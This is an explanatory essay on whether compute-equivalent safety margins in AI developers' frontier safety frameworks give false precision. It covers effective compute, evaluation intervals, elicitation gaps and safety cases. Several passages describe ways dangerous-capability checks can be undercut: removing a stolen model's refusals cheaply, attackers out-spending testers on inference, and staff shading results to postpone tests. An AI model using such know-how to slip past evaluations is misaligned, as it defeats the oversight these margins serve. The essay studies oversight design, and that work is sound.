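# Do Compute-Equivalent Safety Margins for Dangerous AI Capabilities Give False Precision?

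## What a compute-equivalent safety margin is and how it is calculated

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as real help with building a biological weapon. A compute-equivalent safety margin is one way to express how far a tested model still is from such an ability, as a multiple of computation. A margin of 6x means the model would need about six times as much training to reach the ability, counting better methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted multiples of this kind in 2023, and Google later did the same. People disagree about whether anyone knows enough to state such figures.

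### Why a test result needs a margin

A language model's abilities come from training on huge amounts of text and code, not from being programmed one by one, so a developer learns what a model can do largely by testing it. Several developers have therefore published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. Once a model has one of these threshold capabilities, the developer must provide stronger protection, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or limits on who may use it. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed several, including the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats and the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks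 on weakly defended organisations.

Some tests are short multiple-choice quizzes. Others are closer to field trials. In one that the Forum describes, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, so that the developer can measure how much the model raises their success rate. The result of either kind of test applies to one model on one date, as one team of testers used it.

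After a test, developers usually train the model further, fine-tune it (train it on narrower material) or connect it to new tools, and then build its successor. Testing at every step is impractical. Anthropic (2023) gave the reasons in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy: developers train models in discrete sizes, checking a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious evaluation can take a long time. So a model can reach the dangerous level of capability between two tests without anyone noticing.

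Testers may also underestimate what a model can do. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more attempts, and a determined user may be better at it than the testers were. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers elicited and what such a user could elicit. Safety training can widen the gap, because a model that refuses a dangerous request scores badly even when it has the knowledge. Anthropic judged that someone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove the refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. Under its policy, it therefore treated a model as dangerous if extra work within that 1% would bring out the dangerous ability. It also conceded that no method could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

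Spending on inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it, also affects what the model can do. With more of it, a model can reason at greater length before it answers, or attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the best attempt. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) examined two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, on a set of puzzles that people find easy. The o1 models scored at most 32%, and o3 reached 88%. But the most expensive o3 runs cost about $3,000 a puzzle and used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of the cheapest o1 runs, and OpenAI had also tuned o3 for these puzzles. Nobody can tell from those scores how much of the gap came from a better model, but they show how much a score can depend on the budget. An attacker with one valuable goal may spend more on it than a tester spends on each of a thousand questions.

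### Effective compute

To express the safety margin as a multiple, a developer needs a scale for comparing models. The obvious candidate is physical training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take one such chip roughly 53,000 weeks.

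A count of operations leaves out method, though. With better algorithms or cleaner data, a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so two models with equal counts may differ a good deal. Effective compute corrects for this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual definition:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain

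The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) applied an early version of the idea to the largest AI experiments and estimated that their effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. That figure is the product of a 25-fold gain in efficiency and an increase of about 300,000-fold in physical compute.

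Researchers also apply the idea to single techniques. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the extra training compute that would have improved performance as much as the technique did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as f(C), where an old method needs compute C to reach some performance and a new method needs only C/f(C). The gain depends on C because the same technique can save more compute in a large training run than in a small one, so a single multiplier for "better methods" is a simplification. In a made-up example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵.

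Developers and researchers estimate effective compute from scaling trends, the regular improvements in performance as training has grown. Roughly, a developer trains a series of models with a fixed method and plots their pretraining loss, a model's average error at predicting text before later training, against the number of operations used. It then trains a new model with better methods, measures its loss, and uses the curve to estimate how many operations the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. Suppose the last model tested is at 10²⁵ operations on the old curve, and the new model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a loss that would have required 4 × 10²⁵ with the old method. Physical compute has grown 2x and the efficiency gain is 2x, so effective compute has grown 4x.

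Outsiders, who lack such experiments, work backwards from published models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D the amount of training data. The other letters are constants to estimate. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each parameter and each item of data counts for more each year, at a constant exponential rate, and looked for the rate that best fit the record. They tried around 90 variants of this statistical model. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95%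 confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

That estimate covers pretraining only. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect any of a model's later training, in which it learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Heim and Koessler explain that effective compute is always relative to a chosen measure of performance. Loss changes smoothly with compute but may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Scores on practical tests are more closely related to the risk, but they can jump. A developer who reports "4x" has chosen between these measures, even if the report doesn't mention it.

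### The interval and the buffer

"Margin" can refer to two different quantities. The evaluation interval is how much effective compute a developer may add, or how much time may pass, before it must test again. The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold, which is the test result that raises an alarm, and the dangerous capability itself. Developers create this buffer by making the test easier than the real task, so that a model reaches the threshold before it has the dangerous capability.

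People confuse the interval and the buffer partly because both are given as multiples of effective compute, and the multiples have been similar. Anthropic's first policy paired a 4x interval with a 6x buffer, and Google's first framework used 6x for both. A developer can keep to an interval just by comparing its new model with the last one it tested. But to set a buffer, it needs to know how much more training would turn a model that just trips the alarm into a dangerous one, before any dangerous model exists.

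The buffer and the testing interval also have to be chosen together. Suppose the threshold capability is at 60 units of effective compute and the buffer is 6x, which puts the alert threshold at 10 units. In the worst case, the developer tests just below that threshold, at 9.9 units, and the test doesn't trigger the alert. With a 4x interval, the next test comes at 39.6 units. It triggers the alert late, but effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 60, which gives the developer time to react. With a 6x interval, the next test would come at 59.4 units, leaving almost no time. Anthropic chose a buffer larger than its interval for this reason, so that training could continue safely while the evaluations ran.

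### A worked example

A safety team learns little from a multiple of compute until someone converts it into time. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a margin of m lasts ln m / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rates and exchange rate below are illustrative.

If physical compute and efficiency each grew threefold a year, g would be 9. A 4x interval would then last ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months, and a 6x buffer would last ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or 9.8 months. The value 9 is convenient but not established. According to Heim and Koessler, physical training compute has grown about 4x a year since 2010, and the halving time that Ho and colleagues found implies that efficiency grows a little under 3x a year. Together, these rates give a g of about 11. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is 10x a year for efficiency alone, with an 80% range from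 2x to 50x.

If progress instead runs twice as fast, the 9x gain that took a year takes six months, and every margin lasts half as long. Because growth compounds, two such gains in a year multiply to 81x (9 × 9), not 18x.

| Margin | Time at 9x a year | Time at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x evaluation interval | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6x safety buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 1.5x left after a late alarm | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

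Progress does sometimes change pace this much. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before. Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report a sharper change in OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity (another way of stating loss) has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Neither figure converts directly into effective compute, but a developer that sets its margin as a fixed multiple and plans staffing and deadlines from last year's growth can end up with half the time it planned for.

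Both companies' first policies also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning. If growth were steady, this calendar rule would usually trigger a test first, since effective compute would have to grow more than 256x a year for a 4x step to take less than three months. But growth inside a company is not steady. A single large training run can take a model through several multiples of effective compute, and the compute rule then requires a test partway through the run.

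The example so far assumes that testers saw everything the model could do. Suppose instead that they gave it a tenth of the inference compute that an attacker would use. To compare this shortfall with the buffer, the developer needs a training-inference exchange rate, which is how much training compute would bring the same gain as a given increase in inference compute. If 10x more inference compute brings the same gain as 3x more training compute, the model performs for the attacker like one with three times the effective compute, and the 6x buffer shrinks to 6 / 3 = 2x. At 9x growth a year, the developer has 3.8 months, not the 9.8 it believed it had.

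A bigger problem than the lost time is that the remaining 2x buffer doesn't cover the 4x interval between tests. With the attacker's budget, the model that passed its test at 9.9 units becomes dangerous at 20 units instead of 60, but its next test isn't due until 39.6. The developer can follow its schedule exactly and still run that test at about twice the danger point. If the attacker used 100 times the testers' inference compute, and the same exchange rate held over the whole range, the adjustment would be 3 × 3 = 9x. That is more than the entire original buffer, so the model could be dangerous in the attacker's hands before the developer's tests raised an alarm.

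A developer can respond by testing with more inference compute, testing more often or enlarging the buffer, and can calculate the size of each correction if the relevant rates are known. Critics and defenders of the method disagree about whether anyone can supply those rates. Critics call the resulting multiples false precision, meaning that they are more exact than the evidence allows. Some would replace them with a qualitative red-team allowance, in which expert testers who attack the model judge how much ability the tests may have missed and describe it in words. Defenders answer that people can check and correct a rough number if it is written down, which they can't do with an unwritten judgment.

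## The case that the margins claim more than anyone knows

The charge of false precision combines four independent complaints. Critics doubt that anyone knows how much compute it takes to reach a dangerous capability, and they doubt that one figure can cover several dangers. They also point out that some abilities depend on techniques nobody has found yet, and they expect people to trust a precise figure too much or adjust it to suit themselves. Much of the criticism addresses Anthropic's early policies because those gave figures. Anthropic has since replaced those policies, most recently with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

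### A distance to an unmarked point

A developer can find one end of its safety buffer, the alert threshold, by testing. It has to guess where the other end is because it hasn't yet seen a model with the dangerous capability.

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, makes this argument in the most detail. It lists the assumptions a developer makes when it tests for precursors, the weaker abilities that ought to appear before a dangerous one. The developer chooses a precursor, designs tasks that should reveal it, and stops development or deployment if a model succeeds at them. This works only if the compute gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is large enough, and the tests frequent enough, for someone to notice in time. No method exists for predicting the size of that gap, or whether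 there is one, so Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can robustly justify the assumption. They do accept that some abilities come in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by the same two researchers, describes how the gap can fail. It may be smaller than the developer assumed. In the earlier example, where the alarm is at 10 units of effective compute, suppose the danger is at 30 units instead of 60. A model that passes at 9.9 units isn't due for another test until 39.6, well past the danger. More frequent tests would solve that. But the precursor and the danger may also arrive together, perhaps because a third factor produces both, and then no testing schedule gives any warning.

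Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* gave no method for confirming in advance that a test would trigger 6x early, but it did provide for checking afterwards. If a test triggered before stronger safeguards were ready, staff would pause training and investigate. They might find that the test had triggered too early, with a buffer of more than 6x, or that the model was already past the dangerous level, in which case they would lock down its weights.

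Anthropic's later experience suggests that even hindsight may not show where the danger begins. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the employee who led work on that version of the policy, says the company adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The essay's author now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". If the danger begins somewhere in a wide grey zone, a model can be 6x below the zone's upper edge and already past its lower edge.

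This argument defeats the buffer only if nobody can defend even a minimum distance between the alarm and the danger. A developer with good grounds for believing that the danger is at least 6x beyond the alarm doesn't need to know exactly where it is. A writer who posts as Vaniver came close to denying that such grounds exist in *Vaniver’s thoughts on Anthropic’s RSP*, arguing that capabilities might appear suddenly and at an unknown time. One commenter replied that more sensitive tests could make the chance of catching early signs almost as high as anyone liked, so the difficulty was an engineering problem and not a flaw in the core assumption. Vaniver agreed that buffers help, but still wanted any crossing of the danger point to happen in a laboratory that already had the stronger security. More sensitive tests help when there are early signs to catch, but they gain little if the precursor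 and the danger arrive together. The strength of the critics' argument therefore depends a good deal on how often abilities appear without warning in experiments.

The evaluation interval escapes this argument, because a developer can keep to "every 4x" without any view on where the danger lies.

### One figure for several dangers

No critic seems to have published this argument against safety margins in particular, so it has to be drawn from work written for other purposes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) observes that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation and data, while specific abilities, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, can improve quite suddenly. The paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute this. If biology, hacking and autonomous action each follow their own curve, an average over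 them may describe none of them well.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) relied on such an average. The company planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its threshold capabilities, including coding and science, and called the method "an open research question". Suppose the combination gives equal weight to hacking and biology, and a new model has gained 8x in hacking and 2x in biology. The geometric mean of 8 and 2 is 4, which is exactly when the model's test is due. But the 8x gain in hacking is larger than the whole 6x buffer, so if the previous model fell just short of the hacking alarm, this one is already past the dangerous level.

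Formal work on testing often starts from the assumption that this argument attacks. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangers on a single scale of severity, y. Their testers report the highest level at which any test succeeded. If a system's true level is yₜ, the chance that the testers have noticed it passing a threshold y* is

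1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to yₜ

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. At the moment of crossing, yₜ equals y*, the integral is zero, and so is the chance of detection. It rises only as the system moves further past the threshold. So the testers find out late even when every danger lies on one scale, which is a good reason to set the alarm early. If dangers don't share a scale, each has its own delay, and a buffer long enough for one may be too short for another. Bova and colleagues claim only tentative support for the single scale, on the ground that testers report more severe abilities to be harder for AI systems to reach.

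*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also acknowledges that effective compute reduces all progress in methods to one dimension, without separating progress that lets existing abilities be achieved with less compute from progress that creates new ones. A developer could therefore record a 4x gain that brought its models hardly any closer to a new danger, or a 2x gain that brought them much closer. *GATE* still keeps the concept as a useful abstraction.

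The argument works only if abilities diverge between tests by an amount comparable to the buffer. If hacking and biology scores rise at nearly the same rate, the average will work for both. A developer can also set a separate multiple for each danger, though that requires more measurement, so the argument counts only against using one multiple for all of them.

### Techniques nobody has found yet

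Effective compute counts a technique only after someone has discovered it and measured its benefit, so it doesn't show when the next one will arrive. Barnett and Thiergart also make this argument, writing that even a modest advance in elicitation could suddenly raise the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a hacking benchmark, then 100% after researchers gave it better supporting software and several attempts. Anderljung and colleagues make the same point about models already on the market, whose users keep finding prompts and tools that the developer hadn't anticipated.

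Anthropic conceded part of this in Version 2.2. It required a full round of testing after a 4x rise in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, whichever came first. It counted those improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect. It also left some headroom for techniques that a thief might apply to a stolen model, but admitted that estimating their future effect was very difficult.

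A known technique can be hard to place on the scale too, because the compute it saves can grow with the size of the training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by assuming that better methods save the same multiple of compute at every size, and leaves measuring the actual variation to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual formula, capability = efficiency × compute, because progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs.

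*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identifies two difficulties in measuring algorithmic progress. A technique with a large effect at full scale may have only a modest one in a small trial, so a developer may not recognise its importance until after committing to a large run. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline, so two careful teams could report different multiples for the same model.

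A new technique undermines a safety margin only if its gain exceeds the remaining buffer and it reaches attackers before the developer can respond. Whether the gain is that large has to be measured. When a model runs only on the developer's own servers, staff can retest it with the new technique and restrict access if necessary. The argument is strongest for stolen or released weights, because the developer can no longer restrict access to them.

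### Misplaced confidence and gaming

"6x" looks like a measurement, and people may treat it as one. Vaniver feared that Anthropic's policy would handle the first dangerous transition well, persuade everyone that the system worked, and then fail at a later, more serious one. The figure was also not always informative. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* described "red line" and "yellow line" tests, but one commenter could only guess that the yellow line was meant to sit at least 6x below the red.

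The worry about gaming has support from inside a company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that people who find a safety requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter while neglecting its spirit. Its author also felt that Anthropic's risk assessments came under distorting pressure as more demanding requirements approached. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than a raw count of operations, but much harder to measure. It leaves plenty of room for gaming because the developer chooses the datasets, the weights and the baseline, and each choice changes the result. A team whose model comes out at 4.1x might find a defensible reason to report 3.9x and postpone an expensive round of tests.

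Other evidence comes from the debate over legal limits on raw training compute. Even *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which supports such limits, calls them imprecise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways around them, including heavier use of inference compute, distillation (using a stronger model's output to train another with less compute) and fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute. These findings apply only partly to a measure based on performance, which, unlike a raw compute count, would register a distilled model's real ability but would still miss what an attacker could gain from more inference.

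This last complaint holds only if people would trust "6x" more than "still some distance away" and the number is easier to manipulate than the words. Neither is obvious, since a team under pressure can choose its words as carefully as its datasets. The complaint is strongest where the figure settles a decision by itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) would rule out using training compute this way, because it considers compute too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. It would still allow compute to be used to select models for closer examination. Applied to safety margins, the same rule would keep the 4x interval but would not allow the buffer to be used to declare a model safe.

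### The worked example with an uncertain exchange rate

The earlier example assumed that an attacker's tenfold advantage over the testers in inference compute was worth exactly 3x more training compute. Nobody knows the rate that precisely. Suppose the developer can say only that 10x more inference is worth between 10^0.2 = 1.6x and 10^0.8 = 6.3x more training. This range is illustrative, as the 3x was. Dividing the 6x buffer by each value gives the remaining buffer.

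| 10x inference is worth | Buffer left | Time left at 9x growth a year | Danger point for this attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x training | 3.8x | 7.3 months | 38 units |
| 3x training | 2x | 3.8 months | 20 units |
| 6.3x training | 0.95x | none | 9.5 units |

At the top of the range, no buffer remains, and the model that passed its test at 9.9 units was already dangerous in the attacker's hands when it passed. At the favourable end, the buffer is 3.8x, slightly smaller than the 4x interval between tests, so a model could become dangerous before the next test is due at 39.6 units. If the attacker has 100 times the testers' budget and the same rates hold, the remaining buffer is between 2.4x and 0.15x.

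There are good reasons to expect the rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute to vary. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical setting in which a model produces many candidate answers and a scoring system picks the best. In that setting, extra inference beats extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. An attacker can quickly check whether malicious code works, but checking a laboratory procedure is harder, so the rate may well be higher for hacking than for biology. The rate may also fall at large inference budgets. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the inference compute could make good use of most of it.

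### Rejecting numbers or rejecting point estimates

The table replaces one confident figure with a range, which most of the critics would consider an improvement. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield "a very broad plausible range" and no clear line. They still recommend margins of safety, with quantitative and qualitative thresholds that are "good, not perfect". *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* criticizes company policies more harshly, but for measuring too little. It calls for qualitative and quantitative assessment to show how much uncertainty there is. Barnett and Thiergart ask for probabilistic forecasts, and suggest that evaluators could earn some trust by building a track record. They would also have regulators halt development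 when a company can't justify its assumptions, which is a far stricter demand than adding error bars.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) shows how a margin might be stated as a range. It multiplies a model's effective compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how far its deployment reaches, and gives confidence intervals for the factors. If the autonomy factor were between 0.4 and 0.6 and the reach factor between 0.2 and 0.5, the result would be between 0.08 and 0.30 times the model's effective compute, which makes it clear that the estimate is uncertain by a factor of almost four.

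Developers still have to decide what to do when the estimate is a range. If every exponent between 0.2 and 0.8 is equally likely, the median buffer is 1.9x, and there is just under a 4% chance that the buffer is already gone. Vaniver asked whether it is safe enough to go ahead if researchers put a 10% chance on the next 4x of scaling producing a model in the dangerous class. Developers can't answer that by calculating compute. A developer that wanted 4x left even at the worst exchange rate would need a buffer of about 25x. At 9x growth a year, its alarm would go off nearly 18 months before the danger, compared with just under 10 months for a 6x buffer.

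Far fewer critics reject numbers outright. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, comes nearest. She calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and warns that hard-coded limits will probably not reduce the danger. But her warning concerns fixed thresholds in regulation, whereas a company can revise its own margin whenever it learns something. No published critic seems to hold that developers should state no figure for these margins. Defending that position would require arguing from the unmarked point and showing that the gap between precursor and danger could be anything from zero upwards, with no value more likely than another. Any range a developer could honestly give would then be too wide to guide anyone. The developer would still have to decide when to test next, and any rule for that, whether every 4x or every three months,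 contains a number.

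## The case that a rough stated number beats an unstated judgment

Defenders of compute-equivalent margins argue that a developer who decides when to test again is already assuming how much its model can safely improve before then, even if nobody wrote the assumption down. Suppose a company tests every six months and states no compute margin. If its effective compute grows 9x a year, a model can gain 3x between tests, so the company is assuming that dangerous capabilities would take more than 3x the effective compute of the model it last tested. If growth speeds up to 81x a year, the same schedule allows a 9x gain, and the company is now assuming a much larger margin without anyone having decided to.

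A decision to release a model also implies a number, even if nobody states it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a company releasing a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The paper calls current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, but it still encourages companies to start experimenting with explicit limits now.

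This argument shows that a developer's conduct implies a number, but not that anyone has grounds for believing that number. A company may test every six months only because that is when its testers are free. The case for writing the figure down therefore depends on what people can then do with it.

### What a written number makes possible

Outsiders can criticise a written number. Google's first framework gave a figure of 6x, but a later version mentions a "safety buffer" without giving its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave the later version 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because it doesn't explain what the buffer is or what determines how often tests run. Google says it may test more often "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate", but nobody outside the company can tell when that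 condition is met. If Google had stated a multiple, outsiders could use an estimate of growth to work out when the buffer would be exceeded.

Writing the number down also exposes vague thinking. In conversation, someone might say "a 6x buffer" to mean either that the danger is probably within 6x or that it is almost certainly more than 6x away, but only the second is a buffer.

Readers can find a gap in Anthropic's first policy only because it states both its test threshold and its safety buffer. For autonomous action, the policy proposed sample tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic chose the 50% mark to create a safety buffer of 6x effective compute, but gave no calculation linking the two.

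The policy also set out how to correct the figures. If the buffer turned out to be larger than intended, staff had to build new tests and update the published document before training resumed. If a model overshot the danger point, they had to hold a post-mortem and revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often. Anthropic expected that more dangerous levels might need a test every 2x or a larger buffer. It also promised to write internal forecasts of a model's capabilities before each training run, so staff could compare them with the results.

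Written figures also make companies easier to compare. Google's weaker protection against a late alarm is visible only because both it and Anthropic published multiples. Outsiders can propose figures too. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests setting the risk threshold for Anthropic's third safety level a hundred times lower than the threshold for its fourth. If the fourth began at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the third would begin at 1 in a million. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, likewise wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Comparison is harder without figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on argued cases for safety instead of tests specified in advance, and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

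Defenders also want the number set before a release date is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists protection against motivated reasoning as one benefit of setting limits in advance. Suppose a model's effective compute has grown 4.1x since its last test and the launch is two weeks away. Under a written 4x rule, managers must run the test or break the rule. Without the rule, they can skip the test once they persuade themselves that the model isn't meaningfully more capable than when it was last tested.

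The same paper warns that limits give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and a team could still manipulate a 4.1x result down to 3.9x. An auditor with access to the company's data could repeat the calculation from the loss curve and the chosen baseline, but the public can't tell an honest 3.9x from a manipulated one. Research comparing verbal and numerical estimates addresses the separate question of whether people decide better when given a number.

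### Safety factors in engineering

An engineer who expects a beam to carry 10 tonnes may design it to hold 30, a safety factor of 3. The factor allows for things the engineer can't quantify, such as a flaw in the steel, an overloaded lorry or a mistake in the calculations. It is a round number, and engineers don't treat it as a measurement of those unknowns. Defenders of a 6x buffer can argue that it is the same kind of rough allowance.

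Other industries set numerical limits on the probability of catastrophe itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Even in this mature industry, the figures alone don't settle whether a risk in the hundredfold range between those limits is acceptable.

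These industries have records of failure, however. Engineers load beams until they break, and investigators examine crashes and collapsed bridges. A developer can't do this for a capability that no model has reached. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, but pointed out that its higher levels covered systems nobody had built, while the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. It also admitted in its policy that it was unclear how far a model like Claude 2, its best at the time, could be scaled up before it became seriously dangerous. A model that crosses a threshold adds to the record only if someone can establish afterwards where the danger began, and Anthropic's later experience with biological risk suggests that this can be difficult.

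A model also differs from a beam in that it can become more capable after inspection, because someone has published a new trick. Attackers will look for such tricks.

The engineering analogy supports leaving some distance between the alarm and the danger, since engineers generally use larger safety factors when they know less about the material or the load. By that reasoning, developers who lack records of past failures should prefer a 20x buffer to a 6x one rather than abandon the buffer. But engineers use such records to choose between a factor of 2 and a factor of 3, and an AI developer has little comparable evidence for choosing between 6x and 20x.

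### The margin of safety in an inability argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give the margin a more precise role. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The simplest kind, an inability argument, is that the system couldn't cause one even with every restriction removed.

To make that argument, a red team first lists the ways users or the AI itself could cause disaster. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and that any system capable of causing such a disaster should be able to do. Testers fine-tune the model on these tasks and show that it still fails. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is competitive with real attackers at finding dangerous strategies.

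The last two claims involve the margin. A model may learn while in use, or someone may modify it, so the developer can either keep monitoring it or forecast its abilities and show that a comfortable margin remains. The forecast could, for example, extrapolate from the relationship between training compute and capability. The red team also won't find the best scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The developer must therefore either show that the model is far enough from danger that better scaffolding is unlikely to close the gap, or follow progress in scaffolding and keep the weights secure so that it can withdraw the model if necessary.

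Clymer and colleagues measure this margin in task difficulty, not compute. Testers try the model on easier versions of a dangerous task. The margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can complete and the dangerous task itself, such as carrying out a real-world cyberattack without human help.

This is easier to defend than a bare 6x, because testers can watch models pass the intermediate stages. It could also help justify a multiple. Suppose testers build five versions of a hacking task, the fifth being the real danger. Models first manage version one at 1 unit of effective compute, version two at 3 units and version three at 8. Each version took about 2.7 to 3 times as much compute as the one before. If the last two steps are similar, version five will take 7 to 9 times as much compute as version three, or 57 to 72 units. An alarm set at version three would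 then have a buffer of at least 6x. This invented example shows how a developer could argue for the minimum distance that Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can robustly justify, though the argument holds only if the later steps resemble the earlier ones.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities already. They also recommend that regulators hear a "risk case" from independent experts alongside the developer's safety case. A stated margin would give those experts a specific step in the argument to challenge.

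### Approximate continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) openly rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity. The assumption is that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably with more compute, research effort and data, without large jumps.

The assumption doesn't cover how quickly capabilities improve in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think progress could become very fast once AI systems automate research, because research effort would then grow quickly, but capabilities could still improve steadily relative to the effort and compute going in. This favours stating the interval in effective compute rather than months. If growth speeds up, a rule of "every 4x" makes the tests more frequent, unlike a rule of "every six months".

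Some sudden improvements are acceptable under this approach if they are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, each affects only a narrow capability, and none takes a model from completely incapable to reliable in one jump. Narrowness matters because severe harm usually requires a complex plan, so a model that improves suddenly in one skill will still lack others. This is less reassuring when a human attacker can supply the missing skills.

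If continuity failed, developers would need wider margins, and the cost would rise quickly. At 9x growth a year, a 100x buffer would require a company to start protecting its models about 25 months before they became dangerous. Shah and colleagues conclude that adequate protection becomes economically infeasible if capabilities are completely unpredictable. If capabilities could jump by any amount at any time, no finite buffer would be enough, and a developer would have to treat every new model as dangerous or stop building more capable ones.

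If dangerous capabilities appeared abruptly, unwritten judgments would fail too. An expert who calls a model "still some distance away" is also counting on some warning before it becomes dangerous. The possibility of abrupt jumps is therefore an argument against relying on tests for early warning at all, whether the results are expressed in words or numbers.

Shah and colleagues consider the evidence for continuity relatively robust, but they note that many studies of sudden abilities vary model scale while keeping the scaffolding fixed, so they may miss jumps from better scaffolding. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they worry that outsiders may discover such improvements for models already in use.

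### When the range includes "no margin left"

Defenders can answer the charge of false precision by having the developer state a range instead of a single figure, name the assumption that most affects it, and act on the unfavourable end. Nobody seems to have published this reply in full, though *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* contains parts of it. The paper gives confidence intervals and sets a small minimum on the reach factor for any highly capable model, so that even a model in an isolated test environment never counts as free of risk.

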